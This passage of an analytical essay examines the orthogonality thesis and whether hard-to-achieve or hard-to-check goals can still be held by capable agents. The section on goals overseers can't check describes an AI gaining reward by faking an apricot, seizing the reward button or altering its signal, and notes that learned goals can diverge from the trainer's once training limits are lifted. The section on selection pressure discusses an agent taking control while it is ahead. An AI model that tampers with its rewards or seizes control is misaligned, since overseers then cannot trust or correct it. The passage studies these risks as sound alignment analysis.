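Yudkowsky's other example of a goal that nobody could achieve for pay is to make the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time. All three computational tasks are trivial for this goal. Every outcome scores 0, so every plan, including doing nothing, has an expected score of 0 and is optimal. It also takes no work to determine that no plan succeeds. The goal is contradictory rather than intractable, so neither a faster computer nor more information would help.

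It can be hard to tell a contradictory goal from an intractable one. If a dispatcher has 100 parcels to deliver and no timetable can meet every shop's request, then the goal of satisfying every shop is contradictory, but the dispatcher may need exponential time to discover this. Until then, the dispatcher can't tell this case from one where a timetable exists but is hard to find.

Armstrong treats impossible goals differently from Yudkowsky in *General Purpose Intelligence*, because he asks only whether an agent could have a goal, not whether it could optimize for it. One of his examples is the goal of disproving modus ponens (the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B") within classical logic. Armstrong considers this a perfectly good goal for an intelligent agent, which would soon realize that it has to prove classical logic inconsistent and could start looking for a proof.

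### Bostrom's and Armstrong's exceptions

Bostrom claims only that "more or less any" level of intelligence could go with "more or less any" final goal. He notes that a complex goal takes up memory, and that an agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to its decisions, which requires processing power. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An agent may also sensibly discard part of its utility function if that part isn't likely to be worth the memory it uses, such as detailed rules for situations the agent will probably never face.

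None of these exceptions concerns the search for a good plan. Bostrom doesn't need such an exception, because he treats intelligence as a general skill rather than as success at a particular goal. An agent could be a brilliant planner, want the hash of the universe to be 0, and never achieve it.

Armstrong defends the narrower thesis that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, provided that the goal is "of feasible complexity" and isn't about the agent's own intelligence. The first condition excludes a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, the agent in the second example takes five years each time it "checks its goal", which could also mean checking whether an outcome satisfies the goal. On either reading, feasible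 complexity is about describing and consulting the goal, not about achieving it. The hash goal easily meets the condition, because it fits into one sentence and the scoring rule is quick to apply.

However, Armstrong also says that intelligence depends on whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. Under an informal definition in a footnote, an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. No agent could meet either standard with the hash goal or the goal of disproving modus ponens. The most natural way to reconcile these statements is to judge intelligence by how well an agent would do with a wide range of goals, and to count an agent as having a goal if its plans aim at that goal.

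Some of Armstrong's arguments also require a goal that is easy to score. One of them combines two programs into a single AI. The first program measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the second if progress is too slow. The second is a capable planner whose main goal is to survive, so it works towards the first program's goal. The first program doesn't have to be clever, but it does have to be able to measure progress. It can do this for the number of parcels delivered, but not for customers' lifelong well-being, which is harder to measure. For goals like that, Armstrong has to rely on other arguments, such as the observation that an AI could have any goal that a human has had.

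The table lists the difficulties each author allows as exceptions. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss storage separately, but a paid agent would also have to remember the goal.

| Difficulty | Yudkowsky's strong form | Bostrom | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal takes too much memory | exception | exception | exception |
| Outcomes are hard to score | exception if finding a good plan requires scoring them | exception if the agent lacks the processing power | exception if this cripples the agent |
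| Good plans are hard to find | exception | no exception | no exception |
| The goal is contradictory | exception | not discussed | no exception |
| The goal is about the agent's own mind | exception if it requires a particular way of thinking | exception if it affects the agent's intelligence | exception if it refers to the agent's intelligence |

"More or less any" can't mean "almost all" in the mathematical sense. A commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* points out that if a goal is an order of preference over world states, there are uncountably many goals. (This assumes infinitely many states.) Finite descriptions can cover only a countable number of them, so nearly all such goals are impossible to write down. This barely weakens the thesis, because nobody could describe one of these goals to offer it as a counterexample.

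Readers of Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), a critique of the strong form, discuss the same distinction between having a goal and achieving it. One asks why an agent's goals need to be tractable at all, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor replies that tractability is Yudkowsky's framing and may be too limited, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. The reader notes that the mathematics example is about understanding a goal, not computing how to achieve it. An agent can't aim at a goal it doesn't understand, but it can try to achieve one it understands even without a good plan.

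### Whether the condition makes the thesis empty

The thesis may seem impossible to refute if every hard goal is an exception. Geraschenko (2016), in a comment on Arbital, suspects that people defend a version of it that is true but useless and apply a version that is useful but implausible. Defenders already exclude circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and a better understanding of intelligence might give them reason to exclude more. Geraschenko argues that the thesis is probably false if it covers every goal not yet excluded, and a tautology if it covers only the goals that powerful agents can have. One argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is so vast that some mind must have almost any given goal. Geraschenko compares this to saying that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers.

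Yudkowsky replies that excluding circular preferences doesn't affect the arguments that depend on the thesis, since a friendly agent and a paperclip maximizer could both still exist. He agrees that the argument from the size of the space of minds would prove too much on its own, but says it is only the first and crudest of six arguments.

The paid-agent test also keeps the thesis from being a tautology, because it measures a goal's difficulty by pay(U) rather than want(U). If we used want(U), the thesis would amount to the claim that agents who hold a goal do as well as agents who hold it. With pay(U), the thesis would be false if people could make a trillion paperclips for money while the best possible agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make only a billion with the same resources.

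The thesis would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to see that they are pointless, and this made it less capable. It would also be false if understanding what is morally right motivated anyone who understood it, a view Yudkowsky calls "universalist moral internalism". If that motive were strong enough, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would stop making paperclips when morality required it.

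Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to accept that, for some goal G, a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years could not design an efficient algorithm that pursues G, and that no kind of training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and they are when the goal is making paperclips. The list also includes the claim that a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G. This is true of the hash goal, which Armstrong's exceptions don't exclude, so this claim needs something like Yudkowsky's condition.

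Taylor suggests another way to give the strong form content, by measuring an agent's complexity by the length of its code. The strong form then implies that

code for the agent ≈ code for its intelligence + code for its goal + a constant.

If a general planner takes ten million lines of code and a definition of paperclips takes a thousand, a paperclip maximizer should take little more than 10,001,000 lines. If every working design took 20 million, that would be evidence against the strong form of the thesis.

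But goals like the hash and the apples can't test the thesis, because paid and unpaid agents both fail at them. Evidence has to come from goals that people could achieve for pay. Nobody can yet measure either side of the comparison for superintelligent agents.

Other critics accept the thesis but say it predicts very little. A commenter on *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* complains that it is compatible with any probability, from 0 to 1, that an AI will have bad goals. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* notes that goals can all be possible without being equally likely. Both are right about the weak form. One stable paperclip maximizer would refute the claim that every capable AI becomes benevolent, but it wouldn't show how often developers would build one by accident. On Arbital, Yudkowsky concludes only that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that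 an AI whose builders fail at this won't automatically decide to be nice.

### How efficient the agent has to be

"No extra difficulty" could mean several things. Christiano (2015), an AI alignment researcher, asked on Arbital whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a dumb search with enormous computing power, or also had to be efficient. Some readers had given the thesis a probability of 99%, which Christiano thought was clearly too high if the agent had to be efficient.

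Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about 100% as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the agent's relative efficiency would have to approach 100% as agents become more sophisticated. He thought the thesis was at least "very likely" if 50% efficiency was enough, but that 99% confidence in it was far too high even then. Yudkowsky answered that he had not chosen the figure lightly.

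A standard based on complexity theory would be much looser than either of theirs. A problem in P stays in P even if solving it takes a million times as long. If "as tractable as the goal" only meant that the agent's problem was in the same complexity class, a paperclip maximizer could meet the condition and still be far too slow to compete.

Christiano described three ways in which the thesis might fail.

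- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal. Suppressing them takes constant effort, and an agent that simply wants to expand its influence might be able to spend less on this.
- Some useful algorithms may be built to optimize what an agent senses. Redirecting them towards the outside world might always take a fixed share of the agent's resources.
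- An agent's parts may have to reflect its goal even in their detailed behavior. If only 0.0000001% of the agent's memory describes the goal, small parts can't contain a copy, so agents with complex goals may have to do slightly more work. An agent could instead have a short pointer to its goal, such as "whatever is written in that envelope", but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals.

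In all three cases the goal itself could be tractable, so these would be counterexamples to the strong form. Christiano offered them as possibilities, without evidence that any is true, and cared more about the general point that nobody really understands the matter. Christiano also thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to turn out to be hard to optimize for.

According to Christiano, the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, which shows nothing about efficiency. Yudkowsky's own article supports this assessment. It mentions designs for agents that can reason about themselves and keep any utility function, but as of early 2017 their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. A function such as 2^(2ⁿ) reaches about 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10. Yudkowsky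 replies that there is no known reason why more efficient versions should be possible for benevolent agents but not for paperclip maximizers. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish 95% efficiency.

Christiano called a 5% loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic" and illustrated this with a race between two projects, in which the more productive one takes over the world. If luck typically leaves each project between half and twice as productive as expected (log-normally distributed, with a standard deviation of a factor of two), a project with a 5% disadvantage still wins about 48% of the time. The disadvantage matters more if luck averages out. If each project's luck were redrawn independently in each of 100 rounds, and the project with the higher geometric average productivity won, the weaker one would win only about 30% of the time.

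Larger losses of efficiency matter far more. In the single-round race, a project that is half as efficient wins about 24% of the time, and one that is 10% as efficient wins about 1% of the time. Christiano worried more that people can easily persuade themselves that an approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective, which would leave it with practically no chance of winning.

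## Arguments about orthogonality that mistake one kind of hardness for the other

Yudkowsky defends the orthogonality thesis partly by pointing out that nobody would find it especially hard to work out how to make paperclips. A commenter on Arbital objects that this is about how hard goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. Critics of the thesis need the same distinction, because they can easily show that a goal is hard to achieve or check and conclude too quickly that no agent could have it.

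### Goals that nobody can optimize for

1. An agent has a goal only if it can find the best plan for achieving it.
2. For some goals, no agent can find the best plan.
3. So no agent can have those goals.

Few people would defend the argument in this reconstructed form, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) conflates some of the same ideas. It grades AI agents by the complexity of their goals, and suggests measuring complexity by the length of a goal's shortest description, the unpredictability of its target states, or the computation needed to achieve it. These measures can give opposite results, since the SHA-512 goal fits into one sentence but is computationally infeasible to achieve. The paper also links the simplest goals to P and some complex ones to NP, as if belonging to NP made a goal hard, but NP also contains all the easy problems in P.

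An agent can have a goal without being able to find the best plan for achieving it, as chess shows. A finished game is trivial to score, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Perfect play is far harder. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, and in 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can play that game perfectly, whether or not P = NP. The proof doesn't establish how hard the ordinary board is, because that is a single case. Yet millions of people try to win at chess by looking a few moves ahead and judging which positions seem promising.

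A computer can also choose chess moves by looking ahead. A position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking four moves ahead, two for each player, means examining about 1.5 million sequences, and looking ten moves ahead means examining about 3 × 10¹⁵. As *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* points out, a chess program that searches in this way needs only the rules and a very large amount of computing power to play as well as we like. Running the program on a faster computer improves its play without changing its goal.

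A more plausible premise would be that an agent has a goal only if it chooses some actions because it expects them to serve the goal better than others would. Chess players easily meet this condition. With this premise, the argument rules out only goals that give an agent no basis for choosing between actions. It is still a useful warning to defenders of the thesis, because a superintelligent agent might be unable to get what it wants.

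### Hardness theorems about planning

1. An agent that pursues a goal has to solve planning problems.
2. Planning with incomplete information is PSPACE-hard, and without a time limit it is undecidable.
3. So no agent can efficiently pursue arbitrary goals.
4. So the orthogonality thesis is false.

This argument is also a reconstruction. The theorems are correct, but like other hardness results they are about whole families of problems, and they don't show that every problem in a family is hard. Couriers, for example, deliver most of their parcels despite having incomplete information.

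Even if planning were hopeless for everyone, that wouldn't count against the orthogonality thesis, because the theorems hold whatever the goal is. In the example of the courier with the faulty remote control, one courier might want to get through the gate to bring a donated heart to a hospital, and another to bring wire to a paperclip factory. Both face the same buttons, matrices and probabilities, so the same plan is best for both. Renaming the target turns any hard planning problem with a strange goal into an equally hard one with a humane goal.

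To refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic has to find a difficulty that affects some goals and not others. Some goals require more planning than others in the same world. Suppose 40 yes-or-no facts describe a world, and the number of paperclips depends on only ten of them, which change independently of the other 30. A paperclip maximizer can plan with just those ten facts, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. An agent that cares how everybody's life goes may need all 40, or about a trillion states. If the difficulty of planning favored any goals, it would favor simple ones over humane ones, the opposite of what most critics of the thesis hope. It also wouldn't refute the strong form of the thesis, because the strong form already has an exception for the goal's own difficulty.

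### Goals that no agent can fully evaluate

1. An agent can pursue a goal only if it can score every possible outcome.
2. For some goals, no algorithm can score every possible outcome.
3. So no agent can pursue those goals.

The halting problem makes the second premise true, but the first is false. An agent that wants to write halting programs can avoid loops and recursion, so it never has to judge programs it can't analyze.

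The agent doesn't need exact scores either. Suppose that for each plan it can only work out a lower limit L and an upper limit H. If

L(a) > H(b),

then plan a is better than plan b. A courier who wants to improve customers' lives might estimate that delivering the insulin first is worth 60 to 80 points, and delivering the magazines first 20 to 50. The insulin should go first, although neither score is known exactly. If a third plan is worth between 40 and 90 points, these limits don't settle whether it is better than the first, so the courier has to guess or think for longer.

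An agent that accepts only what it can prove may do well at a goal but miss the highest possible score. Suppose the goal is to write a program of at most 10,000 characters that runs for as many steps as possible and then stops. An agent can easily write one that provably runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps before stopping, and then improve on it. But the longest-running programs within this limit take too long for anyone to check by waiting for them to stop, and there may be no short proof that they will.

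AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a post about giving AIXI a utility function over states of the world, makes the related argument that this fails if the world is at least as complex as the agent, because none of the agent's hypotheses would then simulate the world's true state and the agent could never apply its utility function to that state.

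This argument is right about exact scores, but an agent can often manage without them. A courier's map leaves out nearly everything in the town and still shows how to reach the bakery. The argument is more worrying if the agent's model contains nothing that corresponds to the goal. An agent might predict its camera images very accurately with a model that doesn't represent parcels, and it would then have nothing to count when it tried to maximize deliveries.

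So there is a limit, but it is much narrower than the argument claims. If an agent's best estimate is that every available action would serve a goal equally well, the goal can't guide the agent's behavior. This is true of the goal of making a number of apples both even and odd and, for all practical purposes, of the SHA-512 goal.

Undecidability alone rarely has this effect. Suppose an agent should press the left button if a certain program halts and the right button if it doesn't. The agent can do better than pressing a button at random by first running the program for a billion steps. If the program halts in that time, the agent should press the left button, and if it doesn't, the agent has at least some reason to prefer the right one. A less capable agent might not think of running the program, so which goals an agent can act on depends to some extent on its intelligence.

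### Goals that overseers can't check

1. Developers give an agent a goal by rewarding outcomes that satisfy it.
2. For some goals, overseers can't tell which outcomes satisfy them.
3. So no agent can have those goals.

This reconstruction treats the agent, its trainer and its overseer as one evaluator. The agent evaluates plans before it acts. The trainer, who may be a person or a program, scores results during training and so shapes what the agent becomes. The overseer watches the finished agent and may correct it or shut it down. The three can have very different information. For example, a courier may know that a parcel is in the wrong garden, while a dispatcher who sees only a photo of the parcel on grass does not.

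The conclusion doesn't follow. When a trainer can't check a goal, it is harder to instil on purpose, but an agent can still acquire it without anyone rewarding it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that highly capable AI systems could learn internal goals that generalize beyond the situations they were trained on. Such a goal might match the trainer's in every training example and differ from it elsewhere.

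Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates this with an AI that should put an apricot on a plate. An observer presses a reward button when they see one there. A more capable AI could earn the reward by making a fake apricot, taking control of the button, or changing the button's signal. In a simple model, E is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, and R is the reward. During training, limits on the AI's actions ensure that R = E. Once those limits are gone, the AI can get R = 1 while E = 0, with less effort than a real apricot would take. An AI that wants R and one that wants E may behave identically throughout training, so the trainer can't tell from the rewards which one they have produced.

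The article suggests teaching the AI to identify the hidden cause of what it observes, so that it pursues the apricot and not the image of one. Another suggestion is to widen the AI's range of actions in stages. At first, the AI receives a second signal when it has earned a reward by cheating. The trainer later switches this signal off, hoping that the AI has learned not to cheat in general. Yudkowsky is less optimistic about this staged training, because the AI might learn only not to tamper with the reward, and still go wrong if somebody else did.

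Designers can also change who does the evaluating. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes agents that plan by using the reward function to score the observations they predict, instead of predicting what reward they will receive. Such an agent has no reason to seize the button, though a convincing fake apricot might still fool it. An approval-directed agent chooses each action according to whether a human would approve of it, without planning to win more approval later. But people then have to trust the agent's model of human judgment, and agents that plan ahead may be more capable.

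Christiano has a more serious worry about goals that are hard to check. According to Arbital, he gives significant probability to the idea that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited computing power, though he doesn't consider it the most likely possibility. One possible reason for this limit is that such an agent has to keep retraining its own parts, and can only supervise them adequately with direct functions of sense data, such as what a camera shows.

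The agent would then be in a trainer's position, with its own parts as the trainees. It might be able to tell real apricots from fakes when it thought carefully, but it couldn't think carefully about billions of small internal changes. Parts that were good at producing the appearance of apricots might therefore take over.

Suppose aliens whom nobody could fool paid for real apricots. An agent that wanted only the payment would have to produce real apricots, and could use the payments to train its parts. An agent that wanted apricots for their own sake would have no such reliable signal and might end up making fakes. In the notation of the last section, want(U) would be lower than pay(U), which would refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

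AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing power, can only have goals about its sense data. Yudkowsky points out that this isn't a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, which requires at least one possible design for each goal, not that every design suit every goal. People also seem to care about things they will never observe, as when they write wills. This suggests that agents with limited computing power can have goals about the outside world, but not that such goals would survive in a far more powerful agent that kept retraining itself. It would be a problem if they didn't, because most of what people want from AI concerns the world and not the AI's sensors.

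### The cost of switching goals

Some objections to the thesis concern demands on resources other than those of evaluation or optimization. The AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design (somebody could build an agent for any goal) from orthogonality at run time (a finished agent could switch to any goal). Millidge argues that the ability to switch takes substantial resources.

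Some agents have separate parts for predicting the consequences of actions, ranking those consequences, and choosing a plan. We can give such an agent a new goal by replacing only the part that does the ranking. In each new situation s, the agent searches for the action a with the highest value V(a, s), which *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls direct optimization. An *amortized* optimizer does most of its computation during training, which adjusts a function f until it fits many examples of situations and good actions. The agent then just takes the action f(s). This is much faster than searching, but f may be useless for a different goal.

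Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions. A courier who always drives to the same place can memorize the best turn at each junction, which takes about 1,000 entries. Doing this for every destination takes about a million. If a goal can be to reach any junction in an arbitrary set, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible goals, and no memory could hold a table for each. A courier with a map can pursue any of these goals but has to plan every trip. If planning takes one minute and memorizing the turns for one destination takes 100 hours, memorizing saves time only after 6,000 trips. A courier whose destination changes every 1,000 trips would therefore spend less time by using the map.

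Millidge adds that a system trained for a single reward may never learn facts that don't affect that reward, so it can't use them later for another goal. Millidge therefore expects capable systems to trade some flexibility for efficiency. Many systems combine the two methods. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo uses learned judgments to guide its search. People also act from habit in familiar situations and plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

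This is a good argument against assuming that a capable AI could easily take on any other goal. But as a reader of Millidge's essay points out, the orthogonality thesis is about which goals an AI can be designed to have. A specialized paperclip maximizer could learn efficient habits for making paperclips, just as a specialized doctor does for treating patients. The difficulty of switching may even favor the agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, since an agent that takes up making them for pay has to switch from whatever it was doing before.

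### Goals that change as an agent learns

Taylor's obliqueness thesis challenges the strong form more directly. Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and "diagonality", the opposite view that agents' final goals converge as they become more intelligent. Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but not so much that all agents end up with the same ones.

One reason is that a simple mind may be unable to represent a complex goal. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons, which can avoid extreme temperatures but can't want a job because it has no concept of one. The essay concludes that this "kills the orthogonality thesis stone-dead". Even very intelligent agents have this problem to some degree, because an agent smaller than its world can't represent everything in it.

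A commenter replies that the complexity of a goal's concepts should count as part of its tractability. The comparison with paid agents supports this reply. A worm offered a fortune to get a job wouldn't get one either, so want(U) is no lower than pay(U). But the example does show that "any level of intelligence can go with any goal" is false unless it allows exceptions. Bostrom recognized this when he allowed for goals that don't fit into an agent's memory.

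Taylor also argues that learning can change the concepts in which an agent expresses its goal. A paperclip is a natural concept for someone who thinks in terms of offices and stationery, but less so for an agent that thinks in terms of quantum fields. Such an agent has to decide which arrangements of matter count as paperclips, and its old definition may not settle this. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating a goal into new concepts. Agents working for pay face the same problem, because they have to work out what the aliens would accept as a paperclip, and a more intelligent agent might reach a different answer.

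This is probably a more serious problem for some goals than for others. Couriers didn't stop wanting to deliver parcels when physicists discovered that solid objects are mostly empty space. The problem is much harder for someone who wants to do God's will and then stops believing in God. An agent could also keep its old concept as a rough test, such as "whatever a person in 2026 would have called a paperclip", although applying it to unfamiliar objects might take extra computation.

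Another of Taylor's arguments is about consistency. An agent with perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences would choose the action with the highest expected utility, but finding that action is intractable in a complex world. Less intelligent agents therefore tend to be inconsistent, while more intelligent ones have reason to avoid inconsistencies that others could exploit. This links intelligence to the form of an agent's values, not their content, since an agent can want paperclips as consistently as it can want people to flourish.

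Taylor doubts, too, that we can always separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose a courier thinks that the bridge is jammed with probability 1/4. Crossing it is worth 10 points on clear days and 2 on jammed days, and the tunnel is worth 7 on any day. The bridge has an expected value of

3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 2 = 8,

so the courier chooses it. A second courier thinks that the probability of a jam is 1/2, but cares only a third as much about what happens on jammed days. For this courier, the bridge is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 5.33 and the tunnel 1/2 × 7 + 1/2 × 7/3 ≈ 4.67. Both values are two-thirds of the first courier's, so the two couriers always make the same choice. Their behavior can't tell us whether they differ in what they believe and value. Taylor infers that if intelligence constrains beliefs, it probably constrains values too, but considers this a weaker argument than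 the one about consistency. The strong form doesn't require that there be only one way to describe an agent. It requires only that some efficient agent pursue each goal.

Taylor's main model of an agent with limited computing power is *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by letting many programs bet on them. Different versions can permanently disagree about statements that can't be proved or disproved. But even these beliefs change as the algorithm runs longer and makes them more consistent. If an agent's values resemble such beliefs, then no part of the agent stays fixed while the rest improves.

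This is a reason to doubt the strong form, but it rests on an analogy, and Taylor doesn't claim a rigorous proof. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only three degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, but says it is unclear what question this number answers. The argument is less of a problem for the weak form, because some possible agents could keep their values even if values usually change with intelligence.

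### Selection pressure

An agent with an unusual goal might also lose out to other agents, according to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous lumpenspace. The essay accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that such an agent probably wouldn't keep its goal while repeatedly improving itself and competing with others. Following the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace expects the winners to pursue intelligence itself.

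According to lumpenspace, a paperclip maximizer's goal puts it at a computational disadvantage. It has to keep translating "paperclip" into new concepts, resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals that seek power directly. Even a small disadvantage matters if growth compounds. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and after t years one has 2ᵗ units while the paperclip maximizer has 2^(0.95t). The paperclip maximizer still has 41% of the total after ten years, but only 3% after 100.

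This penalty may not last, because a paperclip maximizer could spend billions of years improving its intelligence and start making paperclips only when there was nothing left to gain by waiting. The essay responds that being able to pursue intelligence as a means doesn't show that the original goal would survive reflection and changes in the agent's concepts. That is true, but it doesn't show that the goal would be lost either.

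The race might also end early, because an agent that gained control of everything while it was ahead would have no rivals left, even if its goal would have been a handicap later. lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection and replies that staying in control would take a lot of intelligence, since the agent would have to repair itself, watch its descendants and anticipate new threats. But these tasks only give the agent another reason to use intelligence as a means.

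Competition doesn't always favor intelligence either. Readers of the essay point out that thinking uses energy and that ants are very successful with little of it. Simple machines that copied themselves quickly might outcompete more thoughtful ones, especially once there were no new sources of energy to discover. Other readers reply that the benefits of intelligence often outweigh the energy it uses, as they have for humans. lumpenspace adds that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The answer probably depends on how much is left to discover.

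The human record is ambiguous. People invented birth control and built monasteries, so they don't simply pursue the reproductive success that evolution selected for. lumpenspace sees rockets and abstract mathematics as evidence that narrow drives broaden as intelligence grows, but people have also kept narrow drives such as their taste for sugar. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because evolved intelligence is tied to values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to have certain kinds of goals, but engineers can build minds without that history.

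*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* distinguishes between an organism's *revealed* and *internal* goals. Its revealed goal is whatever its behavior has been selected to achieve, such as spreading its genes. Its internal goals are those it represents to itself, such as finding food. The essay argues that selection shapes internal goals and intelligence together, and suggests that a theory of this process could help people predict the goals of trained AI systems. Such a theory would be valuable, but it would describe which agents a given process tends to produce, not which agents are possible.

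Several readers made the same objection to lumpenspace. One of them understands the strong form to mean that somebody with a deep understanding of intelligence could build a mind for any goal, with extra difficulty only in proportion to the goal's complexity. On this reading, it doesn't matter which minds would win a competition. The reader isn't sure that even this is true, and mentions the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. (Yudkowsky would exclude this goal because it requires a particular way of thinking.)

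The readers are right that losing a competition wouldn't show that an agent is impossible or needlessly complicated. But part of lumpenspace's argument doesn't depend on competition. If keeping the concept of a paperclip intact takes extra computation, even a paperclip maximizer alone in the universe would have to do that computation. If an agent working for pay could avoid it, that would count against the strong form.

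lumpenspace lists some findings that would count against the essay's view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training goals through major changes in their concepts, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that optimize for intelligence. Evidence of this kind would bear on which goals are likely, a question that defenders of the thesis sometimes treat as settled. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses them of arguing that intelligent agents with hostile goals are possible, and then writing as if there were almost no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a small online poll, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implied that this relationship was extremely weak or didn't exist. It implies no such thing.
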